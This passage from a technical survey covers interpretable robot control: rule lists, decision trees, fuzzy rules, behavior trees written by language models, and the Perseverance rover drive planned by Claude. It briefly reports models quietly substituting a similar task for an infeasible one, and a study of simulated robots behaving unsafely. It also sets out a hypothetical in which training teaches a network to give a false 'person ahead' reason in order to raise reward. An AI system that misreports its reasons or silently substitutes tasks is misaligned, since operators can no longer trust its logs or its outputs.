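| Acrobot | −75.1, under 90 s | −94.2, 509 s | 3 rules, 7 comparisons |

BASIL's scores come from single or "typical" runs, with no measure of spread. The network's scores on Mountain Car and Acrobot appear to have been recorded when it first passed the success threshold in training, so they may understate what it could do. The networks that Ringer and Tokic used as teachers scored −101 and −84 on the same two tasks.

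### Reading BASIL's lists

The lists are short enough to check by hand. This is the one for Mountain Car:

1. If the velocity is above 0, push right.
2. If the position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and the velocity is above −0.07, push left.
3. If the position is above 0.30, push right.
4. If the position is below 0.60, push left.
5. If the velocity is above −0.03, push right.
6. Otherwise, push left.

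Any state that gets past rule 3 has a position of 0.30 or less, so it satisfies rule 4, and rules 5 and 6 never fire. Rule 3 hardly matters either, because the simulator limits the speed to 0.07 and ends the episode at position 0.5, so it would apply only to a car already moving left at top speed near the top of the right-hand slope. The policy is effectively a single rule: push right while moving right, and otherwise push left.

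The Acrobot list can be simplified in the same way. Its first rule requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, which is impossible. Its second rule repeats a comparison, and its third gives the same action as the fallback. That leaves one rule with two comparisons, although Shahnazari and colleagues interpret each of the three rules as a distinct behavior.

Even the CartPole list, with its single rule, is easy to misread. The rule is to push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30. Shahnazari and colleagues explain the second condition as a positive angular velocity, but that condition also holds when the pole is swinging slowly to the left.

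Readers can find these faults, which is an advantage of the lists, but having few rules and comparisons evidently doesn't guarantee that people will understand a policy. The complexity penalty should eventually remove dead rules, because deleting one raises the fitness, but the Mountain Car search stopped after seven generations.

Evolution can produce formulas as well as rules. In 2018, Hein and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve equations for policies. According to Shahnazari and colleagues, that method learned from previously recorded data rather than from live trials. *Kozax* (2025) describes a newer system that evolves a formula for Acrobot directly in simulation. The formula's sign sets the direction of the push. Both Kozax and an older library, DEAP, solved the task consistently, but Kozax found simpler formulas.

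### Soft trees and what conversion loses

A decision tree becomes trainable by gradient descent if its tests can be partly true. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted an idea from 1999 to do this. Each test computes

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

where w·x is a weighted sum of the state quantities, b is a threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. The tree's output is μ times the output of the "yes" branch plus (1 − μ) times that of the "no" branch. For the test "person nearer than 3 m", the term in the inner brackets is 3 − d, where d is the distance. With α = 2 and a person 2.4 m away, μ = 0.77, so 77% of the output comes from the "yes" branch. Moving the threshold to 3.01 m now changes the output slightly, and gradient descent can follow the change.

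Silva and colleagues recommend training such trees with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, rather than with Q-learning. They analyzed a four-state example in which the best threshold was 2.5. The Q-learning update fell to zero at five thresholds, only one of which was the best, so training could get stuck at a worse one. The policy gradient fell to zero only at about 2.465.

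A soft tree isn't readable, because every test mixes all the state quantities and every leaf contributes to every action. To make it readable, Silva and colleagues keep only the quantity with the largest weight in each test, make the test strictly true or false, and keep only the most likely action in each leaf.

This conversion can ruin the cart's two-second braking test. Suppose a soft tree has learned the test as 2v − d > 0, with a weight of 2 on speed v and −1 on distance d. The conversion keeps speed and drops distance, so the test becomes v > 0 and the cart brakes whenever it moves. If the software measured speed in centimeters per second, the weight on speed would be only 0.02. The conversion would then keep distance, the test would become −d > 0, and the cart would never brake.

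In experiments by Silva and colleagues, the drop in score after conversion depended on the task. A converted tree still scored 499.5 out of 500 on CartPole, but on Lunar Lander the score fell from 97.9 to −88. Both converted trees did better than trees fitted to recorded states and actions, which scored 66.3 and −280.9 respectively. For rule lists softened and converted in the same way, scores fell from 500 to 414.4 on CartPole and from 11.3 to 0.7 in a small StarCraft II battle.

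Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, found larger losses when the actions were continuous. A soft tree can steer straight by blending a leaf that steers left with one that steers right, whereas a hard tree has to choose one. Their remedy, developed in work on driving first published in 2022, is to use hard tests from the start of training. The software calculates the action with the hard test but the gradient as if the test were soft. An engineer can then read the same tree that acts during training. Its leaves can hold either fixed actions or short linear formulas.

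The table gives average rewards over five training runs. In the two ring tasks and the figure-eight task, the goal is for one car to smooth the flow of simulated traffic.

| Simulated task | Soft tree | Same tree, converted | Hard tests throughout, fixed actions | Hard tests throughout, two-quantity formulas | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000.0 | 5.0 | 984.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
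| Lunar Lander | 226.4 | −451.6 | 192.4 | 258.4 | 298.5 |
| Lane keeping | 464.7 | −43,526.0 | 374.2 | 458.5 | 478.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 120.9 | 68.1 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.8 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,248.0 | 664.5 | 1,271.7 | 1,280.4 | 1,239.5 |
| Figure-eight | 1,033.2 | 322.9 | 1,003.8 | 1,088.6 | 1,104.3 |

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) applies the same technique in SYMPOL, a method for training ordinary trees with one quantity per test. The trees average about 50 nodes. A neural network estimates the value of states during training but doesn't choose actions. Training is unstable because changing the test at the top of the tree can reroute most states. To compensate, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as the policy improves. Marton and colleagues report that it matches full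 networks on most of their tasks and beats them where the state consists of categories. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis that presents the method again, attributes this advantage to how well single-quantity tests suit categories.

Trees can also grow during Q-learning, without gradients. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with one leaf and splits a leaf only when the expected gain in reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until a split happens, then returns to its starting value. In a simulated navigation task, the trees had about a tenth as many nodes as those from an earlier method and earned more reward.

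### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy rules still allow conditions to be partly true when the robot is running. A membership function gives the degree to which a condition holds. The function for "near" might equal 1 up to 1.5 m, then fall linearly to 0 at 4.5 m. A person at 2.4 m is then near to degree (4.5 − 2.4)/3 = 0.7, and far to degree 0.3.

Suppose the cart's two fuzzy rules, for near and far, gain a third: if the person is near and approaching, stop. If the person is approaching to degree 0.4, the third rule applies to degree 0.4, because "and" usually takes the smaller value. The cart's speed is the weighted average

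(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.47 m/s

Learning adjusts the corners of the membership functions. If "near" ended at 3.5 m instead of 4.5 m, the same person would be near to degree 0.55 and the cart would drive at 0.60 m/s. Since the speed changes smoothly with the corners, a numerical optimizer can tune them. Hein and colleagues did this with particle swarm optimization, in which many candidate settings move toward the best ones found so far. Shahnazari and colleagues object that fuzzy controllers may need large rule sets. An operator also can't attribute a speed of 0.47 m/s to a single rule, because all three rules contributed to it.

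### Searching for programs

In 2018 Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which represents a policy as a program in a high-level language. Their method searched for a program that behaved like a trained network, so it is close to distillation. Later researchers learned programs without a trained network to imitate.

Programs are hard to search for because both their structure and their numbers have to be right. A controller with the correct structure and a badly chosen gain may score so poorly that the search discards it. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for structure from the tuning of numbers. A language model writes new programs from a prompt that includes two of the best so far. The software replaces every number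 in a new program with an adjustable parameter, usually fewer than 20 in all, and an optimizer makes 100 rounds of small random changes to these parameters, keeping those that help. The tuned program and its score go into a database that supplies the examples for the next prompt.

Adding tuning to the search raised the reward from 533 to 591 on a pendulum and from 33.8 to 152.5 on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motor commands. These figures don't measure how readable programs perform against neural policies.

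### Does readability cost performance?

Shahnazari and colleagues conclude from BASIL that a policy can be both fully transparent and high-performing, with no trade-off. But they tested it on only three tasks, with two to six state quantities and two or three possible actions, and a single if-then rule is enough for each. Tasks this simple are unlikely to reveal a trade-off. Even the distilled trees of Ringer and Tokic lost almost nothing on them, scoring 488, −102 and −86 against the network's 500, −101 and −84. On Half Cheetah and Walker2d, trees distilled by the same procedure lost about half of the network's performance.

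In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled existing networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, which were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees or small neural networks. The policies covered 16 tasks, including classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. To estimate readability without asking people, they used two proxies for Lipton's notion of simulatability. The time a computer takes to choose an action represents the effort of tracing one decision, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy.

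They first rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each operation written out and run in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same kind looked equally readable whatever their size, because software libraries hide the difference. After the rewriting, trees scored as more readable than neural networks when measured by time, but when measured by size, a neural network could score as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

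No kind of policy was best on every task. A small neural network gave the best balance of reward and readability on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. The Lunar Lander policy could be simplified up to a point without reducing the reward. On Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables, none of the distilled policies reached the required score. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

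These results depend on the score at which a task counts as solved. Kohler and colleagues report that fairly readable policies can solve Half Cheetah, but they set the passing score at 3,000 after judging some of the usual thresholds too strict. The network that Ringer and Tokic distilled scored nearly three times that, so a policy can pass with about a third of the reward a network can earn.

The stand-ins are also only rough guides to human effort. In one of Kohler and colleagues' examples, a linear policy for Mountain Car multiplies position and velocity by six coefficients to score three actions, then takes the one with the highest score. A processor does this almost as quickly as it makes a few comparisons, but a person would need a calculator and perhaps a minute.

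All the policies in that study are copies of networks, so a low score may reflect poor copying rather than the limits of a readable form. Experiments by Paleja and colleagues help separate these two causes. On Inverted Pendulum, a 256-leaf tree fitted to a network's records scored 155, a 32-leaf tree trained with DAgger scored 777, and a 32-leaf tree that learned directly scored 984. All three are ordinary trees with fixed actions, so the differences come from the training method.

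On Lunar Lander, using fixed actions limited the trees' performance. The DAgger tree scored 185 and the directly trained tree 192, both below the 200 that counts as a successful landing and far below the best network's 298.5. An eight-leaf tree that used formulas instead scored 258 when each formula had two quantities and 300.5 when each had all eight. The more readable trees therefore scored lower on this task, and the tree matched the network only with formulas that were much harder to read.

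Paleja and colleagues also claim an advantage of up to 33% over neural networks. That figure comes from the multi-lane ring and compares their best tree with the average of three networks, one of which did very badly. Compared with the best of the three, the advantage is about 3%. In a simulation of a Michigan highway, a four-leaf tree with 49 parameters scored slightly higher than any of the networks and made no unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. Another four-leaf tree, which used one quantity per formula instead of two, made 30 unsafe changes, so being small and readable was not enough to make a policy safe.

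Readable policies may also be easier to verify. For each task, Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries about whether a policy could choose certain actions in a certain range of states. Proof time rose steeply with policy size, but they tested only neural networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. Their result therefore supports using smaller networks but doesn't show that trees are easier to verify. Paleja and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, for trees, the work of checking how far an input must change before the output leaves a given range grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of state variables.

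### Simulated benchmarks and physical robots

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Bosio and colleagues controlled a model of a commercial quadruped in a physics simulator. The highway experiments use real lane layouts but simulated traffic. Because the simulator brakes hard to prevent crashes, Paleja and colleagues counted any deceleration above 10 m/s² as a collision.

Paleja and colleagues ran one of their trees on hardware in the Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots researchers can operate remotely. The tree controlled one of 14 small robot cars driving around a figure-eight track, while a screen highlighted the tests and branches in use. The demonstration shows that such a tree can drive a physical robot while people watch its decisions live. It included no scores or comparison with a neural controller, so it provides no evidence about how much performance is lost on real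 machines by using a readable policy.

A rule that scores well in simulation can also have problems that would matter on hardware. BASIL's Mountain Car rule reverses the full force of the motor when the velocity crosses zero. The simulator gives the exact velocity and doesn't penalize reversals. On a physical car, sensor noise near zero could make the motor switch back and forth many times a second, unless an engineer added the kind of hysteresis that Nilsson assumed.

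## Behavior trees and controllers written by language models

The rules described so far mostly choose a speed, a push or a direction. A robot that fetches boxes also has to combine skills, such as driving and gripping, and recover when one fails. Engineers often use a behavior tree to organize these skills and recovery steps. Language models can now write such trees from an instruction in ordinary language, so somebody who didn't write the tree may have to judge whether it is fit to run.

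### How a behavior tree runs

The leaves of a behavior tree are conditions, which test the state, and actions, which run a skill. Many times a second, the software sends a signal called a tick to the root, and the control nodes above the leaves pass it down and determine which leaves run. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a node runs only if it receives a tick and then returns success, failure or running to its parent. Conditions normally return success or failure immediately. An action returns running until it finishes.

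A sequence node ticks its children from left to right. If a child returns failure or running, the sequence stops and returns the same status. It returns success only when every child has succeeded. A fallback node, also called a selector, stops at the first child that returns success or running, and returns failure only if all its children fail.

Suppose a warehouse robot with an arm has to bring a box to a packing table. Here is a small tree for the job, with children listed from top to bottom instead of left to right:

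```
Fallback
├─ box on table?
└─ Sequence
   ├─ Fallback
   │  ├─ box in gripper?
   │  └─ Sequence
   │     ├─ drive to box
   │     └─ pick up box
   ├─ drive to table
   └─ place box
```

An action returns success at once if it has nothing left to do, as when "drive to box" receives a tick while the robot is already beside the box. The table shows the tree over three ticks. At tick 1, the robot is carrying the box to the table. Just before tick 2, the box slips out of the gripper. By tick 3, a few seconds later, the robot has driven back to the box.

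| Leaf | Tick 1: carrying | Tick 2: just dropped | Tick 3: back at the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on table? | failure | failure | failure |
| Box in gripper? | success | failure | failure |
| Drive to box | no tick | running | success |
| Pick up box | no tick | no tick | running |
| Drive to table | running | no tick | no tick |
| Place box | no tick | no tick | no tick |

At tick 1, "box in gripper?" succeeds, so the inner fallback succeeds and the main sequence moves on to "drive to table". At tick 2, the same condition fails. The inner fallback tries its other branch, "drive to box" returns running, and the main sequence stops there. Since "drive to table" gets no tick, the robot stops driving to the table and turns back. Once it has picked up the box, the condition succeeds again and the trip resumes. The tree has no separate rule for a dropped box. The robot recovers because the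 tree tests every condition again at each tick, but this works only if the gripper's sensor registers that the box has gone.

The robot would lose this recovery if the main sequence had memory, a setting in some software that makes a sequence resume at the child that was running instead of starting again from the left. Tick 2 would then go straight to "drive to table", and the robot would arrive with an empty gripper. A reader who overlooked the setting would predict the wrong behavior.

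The warehouse cart's rule list can also be written as a tree, using a fallback with four branches, the first of which is a sequence of "person nearer than 1 m?" and "stop". But a rule list ends at the first true condition, whereas a fallback moves on when an action fails. If a brake fault made "stop" return failure, the tick would pass to the next branch, and the cart would try to drive at 0.3 m/s with a person less than a meter away. An engineer converting the list must ensure that "stop" never returns failure.

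### Trees and state machines

A common alternative is the finite state machine, which has a state for each activity and an arrow for each event that switches the robot from one activity to another. The fetching robot would have four states: driving to the box, picking it up, driving to the table and placing it. To handle a dropped box, the machine needs arrows back to "driving to the box" from both "driving to the table" and "placing it".

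Suppose the engineer wants the robot to recharge when its battery falls below 15%. The state machine needs a fifth state, an arrow to it from each of the other four, and a way back. The tree needs only one new branch at the start of the root fallback, a sequence of "battery below 15%?" and "charge". But with this branch, the robot leaves the charger as soon as the battery reaches 15%, because the condition then fails. A state machine would stay in "charging" until some event, such as the battery reaching 90%, moved it out. The tree needs an extra stored value to do the same.

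State machines are easier to read in one respect, because the current state shows what the robot is doing and its arrows show everything that can come next. With a tree, the reader has to trace a tick from the root. Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning*, write that state machines have simpler representations and need less computation, since they wait for events instead of ticking continuously. They add that state machines have traditionally needed more states and transitions to react as quickly as trees.

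Behavior trees have the advantage of established software. Ratnayake and colleagues describe BehaviorTree.CPP, a library that reads trees from XML text files, as the de facto standard in robotics. They cite its use for navigation and recovery in Nav2, the navigation software of the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS 2). Because the logic is in a text file, an engineer can change it without editing program code, whereas most state-machine libraries define states and transitions in code.

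Behavior trees can be stored as text files, which language models can write. Ratnayake and colleagues built a text format for state machines to give them the same advantage. On navigation tasks, language models produced usable plans in this format more often than BTGenBot did, a system that trains a small language model to write trees. The file format may therefore be part of the reason that work with language models often uses trees.

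### From an instruction to a tree

Code as Policies (2022) was an early system in which a language model wrote Python programs that called a robot's perception and control functions. Ratnayake and colleagues object that such code lacks the modularity and verifiability of established forms. A behavior tree is more restricted than Python code, with only a few kinds of control node and leaves from a fixed list, so a short program can check whether it is well formed.

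A cautious procedure has six steps:

1. Engineers list the robot's skills and the parameters that each one takes.
2. A prompt gives the language model this list, the required format and the operator's instruction.
3. The model writes a tree.
4. A parser rejects the tree if it is malformed or uses anything outside the list, and the model may try again.
5. A simulated robot runs the tree.
6. A person reads the tree and approves it, and the real robot runs it.

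Published systems each follow part of this procedure. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes one for groups of simple robots. The software translates a spoken or typed command into English, and a classifier rejects unsafe requests. The prompt then lists every action and condition that the model may use, along with an XML skeleton. The parser counts the model's output as a failed attempt if it contains explanatory text or an unlisted node, or if it lacks a root. Trees that pass run only in a simulator. For real deployments, Majeed and Majid call for further safeguards, including operator approval for sensitive tasks and an emergency stop.

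Someone has to write the list of skills into the prompt and update it as the robot's software changes. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), the robot supplies the list instead. A coding agent, a language model that can use software tools, fetches a "contract" from a server on the robot. The contract lists each skill, its parameters and the conditions under which it succeeds or fails. It also lists the permitted control nodes and can include templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in order and picking up the object where it is found.

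The agent can choose and arrange skills and set their parameters, but it can't change their code. Before the robot moves, its software checks that the tree parses, that every leaf is a listed skill and that every parameter has the right type. If the tree fails a check, the agent receives the specific errors and can retry up to five times.

In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025) give the language model a smaller role. Engineers write the tree by hand, and the model, GPT-4o, only selects which behavior to activate, taking the robot's status into account. For example, if a user tells a drone to do a flip while it is on the ground, the system should refuse and explain why. Engineers can review such a tree once, before anyone uses it, but users can get only the behaviors that the engineers foresaw.

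In all these systems, the language model runs before the robot acts or between its actions. Adami and colleagues report that their model takes about a minute to write a tree, which the robot's own software then runs at high frequency without calling the model again. With the contract system, an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 took 50 to 70 seconds to produce a tree, apparently spending most of that time finding and reading the contract. In preliminary tests with the contract already loaded, writing a tree took 5 to 10 seconds.

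### What the success rates measure

Salfity and colleagues tested the contract on 110 simulated household tasks, such as searching a pantry and then a fridge for bread. They used Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, a much smaller open model, with and without the templates. They counted a task as done if the simulation ended in the required condition. The table combines their two sets of tasks.

| Model | Templates | Task done | No valid tree after retries | Error while running | Ran to the end, goal not met |
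|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | 101 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 106 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | no | 55 | 5 | 37 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | yes | 91 | 9 | 8 | 2 |

Without templates, Gemma failed on 55 tasks, and its tree had passed the check in 50 of them. Sonnet's trees had also passed the check in all of its failures. The check keeps malformed trees off the robot, but passing it is weak evidence that a tree will complete its task.

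Templates helped Gemma most where the tree needed a fallback. On tasks that required searching two places and then putting the object on a table, its successes rose from 0 to 7 out of 12. An engineer had written the pattern these tasks needed, so the higher score partly reflects human design.

The same method worked on a physical wheeled robot, a Husarion Panther running Nav2 and BehaviorTree.CPP, with 14 tasks. One task required the robot to back up and retry if it couldn't reach an elevator, and to return to the lab entrance after three attempts. The researchers blocked its way three times and watched it recover. Templates didn't help here. Sonnet got full marks without them but lost points on the most complex missions when it used them. Small differences between conditions mean little, because each condition had only one tree per task and success was judged by eye.

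Adami and colleagues trained a model for the narrower job of moving and stacking objects on a table. They generated 10,000 simulated scenes and had Gemini 3 Flash write an instruction and a behavior tree for each. They then trained Pixtral, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to produce the tree from the image, the instruction and the list of skills. In 20 tests with photographs of real scenes and familiar kinds of request, every tree succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, which had no special training, produced no usable trees when given the list of skills but no example. With one example tree, Gemini succeeded in all the tests and GPT-5 in 80%.

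CommandSwarm measures the share of trees that the parser accepts. In 50 tests with no example in the prompt, the parser accepted none of the trees from the best-performing model, Falcon3 with 10 billion parameters. After the model was trained on 2,063 pairs of instructions and trees, the parser accepted 72% without an example and 98% with two. Majeed and Majid don't report how often the accepted trees did what the command required.

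Chekam and colleagues report an average score of 0.94 for a drone and a four-legged Spot robot, over 20 combinations of scenario and robot with ten runs each. The score averages three stages: understanding the command, sending it to the right module and carrying it out. When users told the drone to turn for a given number of seconds, it did so correctly in only seven of ten runs, but the score was 0.80 because a perfect result for sending the command to the right module raised the average.

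### Invalid trees and missing preconditions

Invalid trees are the most visible failure and, with a parser in place, the least dangerous. A tree can pass a basic format check and still be invalid. One version of the model that Adami and colleagues trained always wrote well-formed JSON, the text format they use for trees, but none of its trees had the right fields, so none could run.

Answering questions about a job and writing a tree for it are also separate abilities. *ORDER* (Sathi and Tiwari, 2026) invented a physics with its own rules about which objects a robot must handle first, and trained small language models on it. Models that answered questions about the rules well still wrote almost no valid trees until they were trained further on 424 pairs of requests and trees. When the prompt included a full set of rules as a reminder, even these models went back to writing prose and produced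 no valid trees.

A missing precondition is harder to detect because the tree can still be well formed. Adami and colleagues replaced the gripper skills in their list with suction cup skills that the model had never seen. The model used the new names correctly but switched the suction on while the arm was still in its home position, before the arm had touched anything. In the contract experiments, some trees told the robot to grasp an object while it was already holding one.

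A program can check a behavior tree for preconditions that engineers know about. When one object lies on another, Sathi and Tiwari require the tree to contain a test of whether the lower object is accessible. They acknowledge that their check confirms only that such a test is present, not that it refers to the right object.

### Valid trees that do the wrong thing

Some trees run without error but don't do what the user requested. Adami and colleagues told their model to switch the positions of two cylinders. This requires first moving one cylinder to a temporary position, and the list of positions included some. The model's tree instead picked up the green cylinder and put it where the yellow one stood. None of the training examples involved a swap.

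A language model can write a valid tree even when the robot can't do what was requested. Salfity and colleagues made ten such requests, and the models declined between five and seven of them, depending on the model and the robot. In most of the other cases, the model wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. For "call the elevator", one tree drove the robot to the elevator and made it wait. An operator who saw only "tree accepted" would expect the elevator to come.

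Models also include objects in their trees that aren't in the scene. When Adami and colleagues asked for a black object on top of a white one in a scene that contained neither, the model used made-up labels such as "black_cylinder_0" in a perfectly formatted tree. They argue that such a tree is harmless because the first test of the missing object's position fails and the tree halts before the arm moves.

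That depends on how the tree is built. In their design, the position test and the movement are children of a parallel node, which ticks both at once, so a failed test doesn't by itself keep the movement from starting. The movement skill also has to reject a label it can't find. It is safer to check the labels against a list of known objects before running the tree, as the contract system does.

### Reviewing a tree that a model wrote

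A human reviewer could catch many of these errors. For example, someone who knows how suction works would see that it turns on too early. Adami and colleagues checked their trees by hand, and they describe this dependence on people as a limitation that automatic verification should eventually remove.

Trees get harder to review as they grow. The fetch-and-carry tree above has ten nodes. For simple tabletop jobs, the trees from the specially trained model averaged about 30 nodes, Gemini's 52 and GPT-5's 64. These trees are large partly because each small skill, such as opening the gripper, moving to a position or testing for contact, is a separate leaf. A single "pick up" skill would make the tree much shorter, but the reviewer would have to trust the code or neural network inside it.

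A coding agent that writes both the tree and the skills can hide logic in the skills without anyone intending it. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) had Claude Code program Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a language called Playful. A Playful script consists of statements that link conditions to actions, and their order doesn't matter. The software evaluates all of them continuously. If two actions need the same part of the robot, such as the head, the one with the higher priority runs. Python modules underneath the script do the sensing and moving.

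The agent had never been trained on Playful, but given a description of the language and a tutorial, it produced two working behaviors. In one, Pepper waves at visitors and goes to its charger when its battery is low. In the other, Pepper patrols a spot and asks people to keep away. But the agent put much of the decision-making into the Python modules. Berenz and colleagues counted 40 logical elements, such as conditions and priorities, in the scripts and 41 in the Python code, so a reviewer who read only the scripts would have missed about half of the logic.

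An expert then wrote guidelines for the agent. The guidelines require, for example, that the script describe the behavior completely and show every safety constraint. With them, the scripts contained 76 logical elements and the Python code contained 19. The second behavior reused 61% of the Python code written for the first, up from 15%. The scripts became longer because they held more of the logic, but a reviewer could find most of that logic in one place.

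Berenz and colleagues consider the resulting scripts easy for an expert to audit. They tested only two behaviors, reported no success rate and left user studies to future work. Salfity and colleagues also leave inspection by operators to future work. Neither study measured how many faulty trees a reviewer would catch or how long the review would take.

### Commands for a rover on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reviewed a language model's commands before sending them to the Perseverance rover on Mars. The commands described a route instead of a behavior tree. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a drive in time. Human planners normally choose a series of waypoints, and the rover's navigation system steers around obstacles between them.

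Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how its model Claude took over choosing waypoints for two drives. The engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analyzed overhead images, built a path from ten-meter segments, then criticized and revised its route. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language made for Mars rovers.

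The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the way.

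The engineers then reviewed the route and made changes that Anthropic calls minor. Its one example is a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Images from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than the overhead images, and the engineers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did the earlier rover Spirit in 2009.

The two accounts differ on what data Claude had. NASA JPL writes that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but its detailed description mentions only orbital images and terrain slopes. Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level images. If Anthropic is right, the engineers could not have found the problem just by reading the commands, however clear they were. They found it because they also had the ground-level images.

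Perseverance drove 210 m on December 8 and 246 m on December 10. The engineers estimate that planning with Claude will take half as long, but neither organization has published measured planning times or a full list of the changes. The two drives make up about 1% of the 45.22 km the rover had driven by October 11, 2026. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still describes planners on Earth as choosing the waypoints.

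## Rules that depend on neural perception and motor skills

A behavior tree can test "box in gripper?" only if other software supplies the answer, and on a robot with cameras that software is often a neural network. Networks may also run the skills that the rules select, such as grasping and walking, or replace the rules. How much of the robot's control software a person can still read and check depends on which of these jobs the networks do.

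### Correct rules, wrong distance

Suppose a person is crouching 0.8 m in front of the warehouse cart, but the network that processes the cart's camera images estimates that the nearest person is 3.4 m away. Neither Rule 1 nor Rule 2 applies, since 3.4 is not less than 1 or 3. If the battery is charged, the cart follows its route at 1.5 m/s and reaches the person in about half a second. Every rule worked as intended for a distance of 3.4 m, so nobody could find the fault by reading the rules.

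Engineers can allow for ordinary measurement noise by moving a threshold. If the distance errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a person at 0.8 m will seem to be more than 1 m away in about 16% of readings. Raising the threshold in rule 1 from 1 m to 1.4 m cuts the share of readings above it to about 0.1%. But no practical threshold would help with a reading of 3.4 m, which probably means the network missed the crouching person and measured someone further back. Averaging several readings may not help either, because consecutive images look much alike and the network is likely to repeat its mistake.

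Extra rules can catch some of these errors. If the distance jumps from 0.9 m to 3.4 m in a tenth of a second, the person would have had to move at 25 m/s, so a rule could stop the cart until the readings make sense. That works only if the network detected the person. A laser scanner gives better protection because it measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, without recognizing a person. If rules 1 and 2 use the smaller of the two distances, the cart stops. It will also slow down for pillars and shelves, which could be a nuisance in a narrow aisle.

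A supervisor can test a robot cart's perception without understanding its neural network. Colleagues can stand, crouch and carry boxes at tape marks 1, 2 and 3 m from the cart while the supervisor compares those distances with the network's estimates on a screen. The test covers only the lighting, clothing and postures they try.

Language models that control robots can fail in a similar way. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when the scenarios were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misinterpreted their surroundings and behaved much less safely. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these results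 don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They suggest that a model can follow a rule in text but break it when controlling a robot because it misinterprets the scene.

### What "person ahead" can hide

Engineers can have a network output a few named quantities, such as "person ahead" or "aisle blocked", and base the rules only on those. Machine learning researchers call this a concept bottleneck. An operator can compare each quantity with the scene and see which rule it triggers. But each quantity has to match its name, and training can change what it represents.

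Suppose a team trains the cart's perception network together with its rules, rewarding fast deliveries and penalizing accidents. The cart sometimes skids on wet floors, but the network has no output for "floor wet". Training can teach the network to output "person ahead" whenever the floor shines, because this slows the cart and increases the reward. The cart then drives well and its rules remain readable, but its log wrongly gives "person ahead" as the reason for slowing on shiny floors.

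A score between 0 and 1 can carry more hidden information than a yes-or-no output. The network might output 0.91 for a person on a dry floor and 0.97 for a person on a wet one. An operator would read both as "yes", but a learned rule could test for values above 0.94 and brake earlier on wet floors. Researchers call this leakage, and it can happen even if the team trains the perception network separately from the rules. A network trained only to recognize people may output lower scores in dim light, and rules fitted to those scores can then use them to detect darkness.

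To reduce leakage, the team can train the perception network on labeled images and freeze it while fitting the rules. The team can also limit each quantity passed to the rules to yes or no, so that it carries at most one bit at a time. An auditor can treat an odd threshold such as 0.94 as a warning sign, and can also count how often "person ahead" is true in images with no person in them.

When all information must pass through named quantities, blocking a leak can make the robot perform worse until someone adds the missing quantity, because the hidden information was useful. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a small test by the data company Toloka with a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task when it controlled the arms directly from images, but in only 25% of attempts at an easier task when it chose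 among preset motions from text descriptions. Either the descriptions or the preset motions could have caused the lower success rate.

### Neural skills inside a readable tree

In the fetch-and-carry tree, "pick up box" is a single leaf, which a neural network could carry out. A person can still read from the tree when the robot will try to pick up the box, what has to be true first and what happens if the attempt fails, but not how the fingers will move or why the robot chooses one grip over another.

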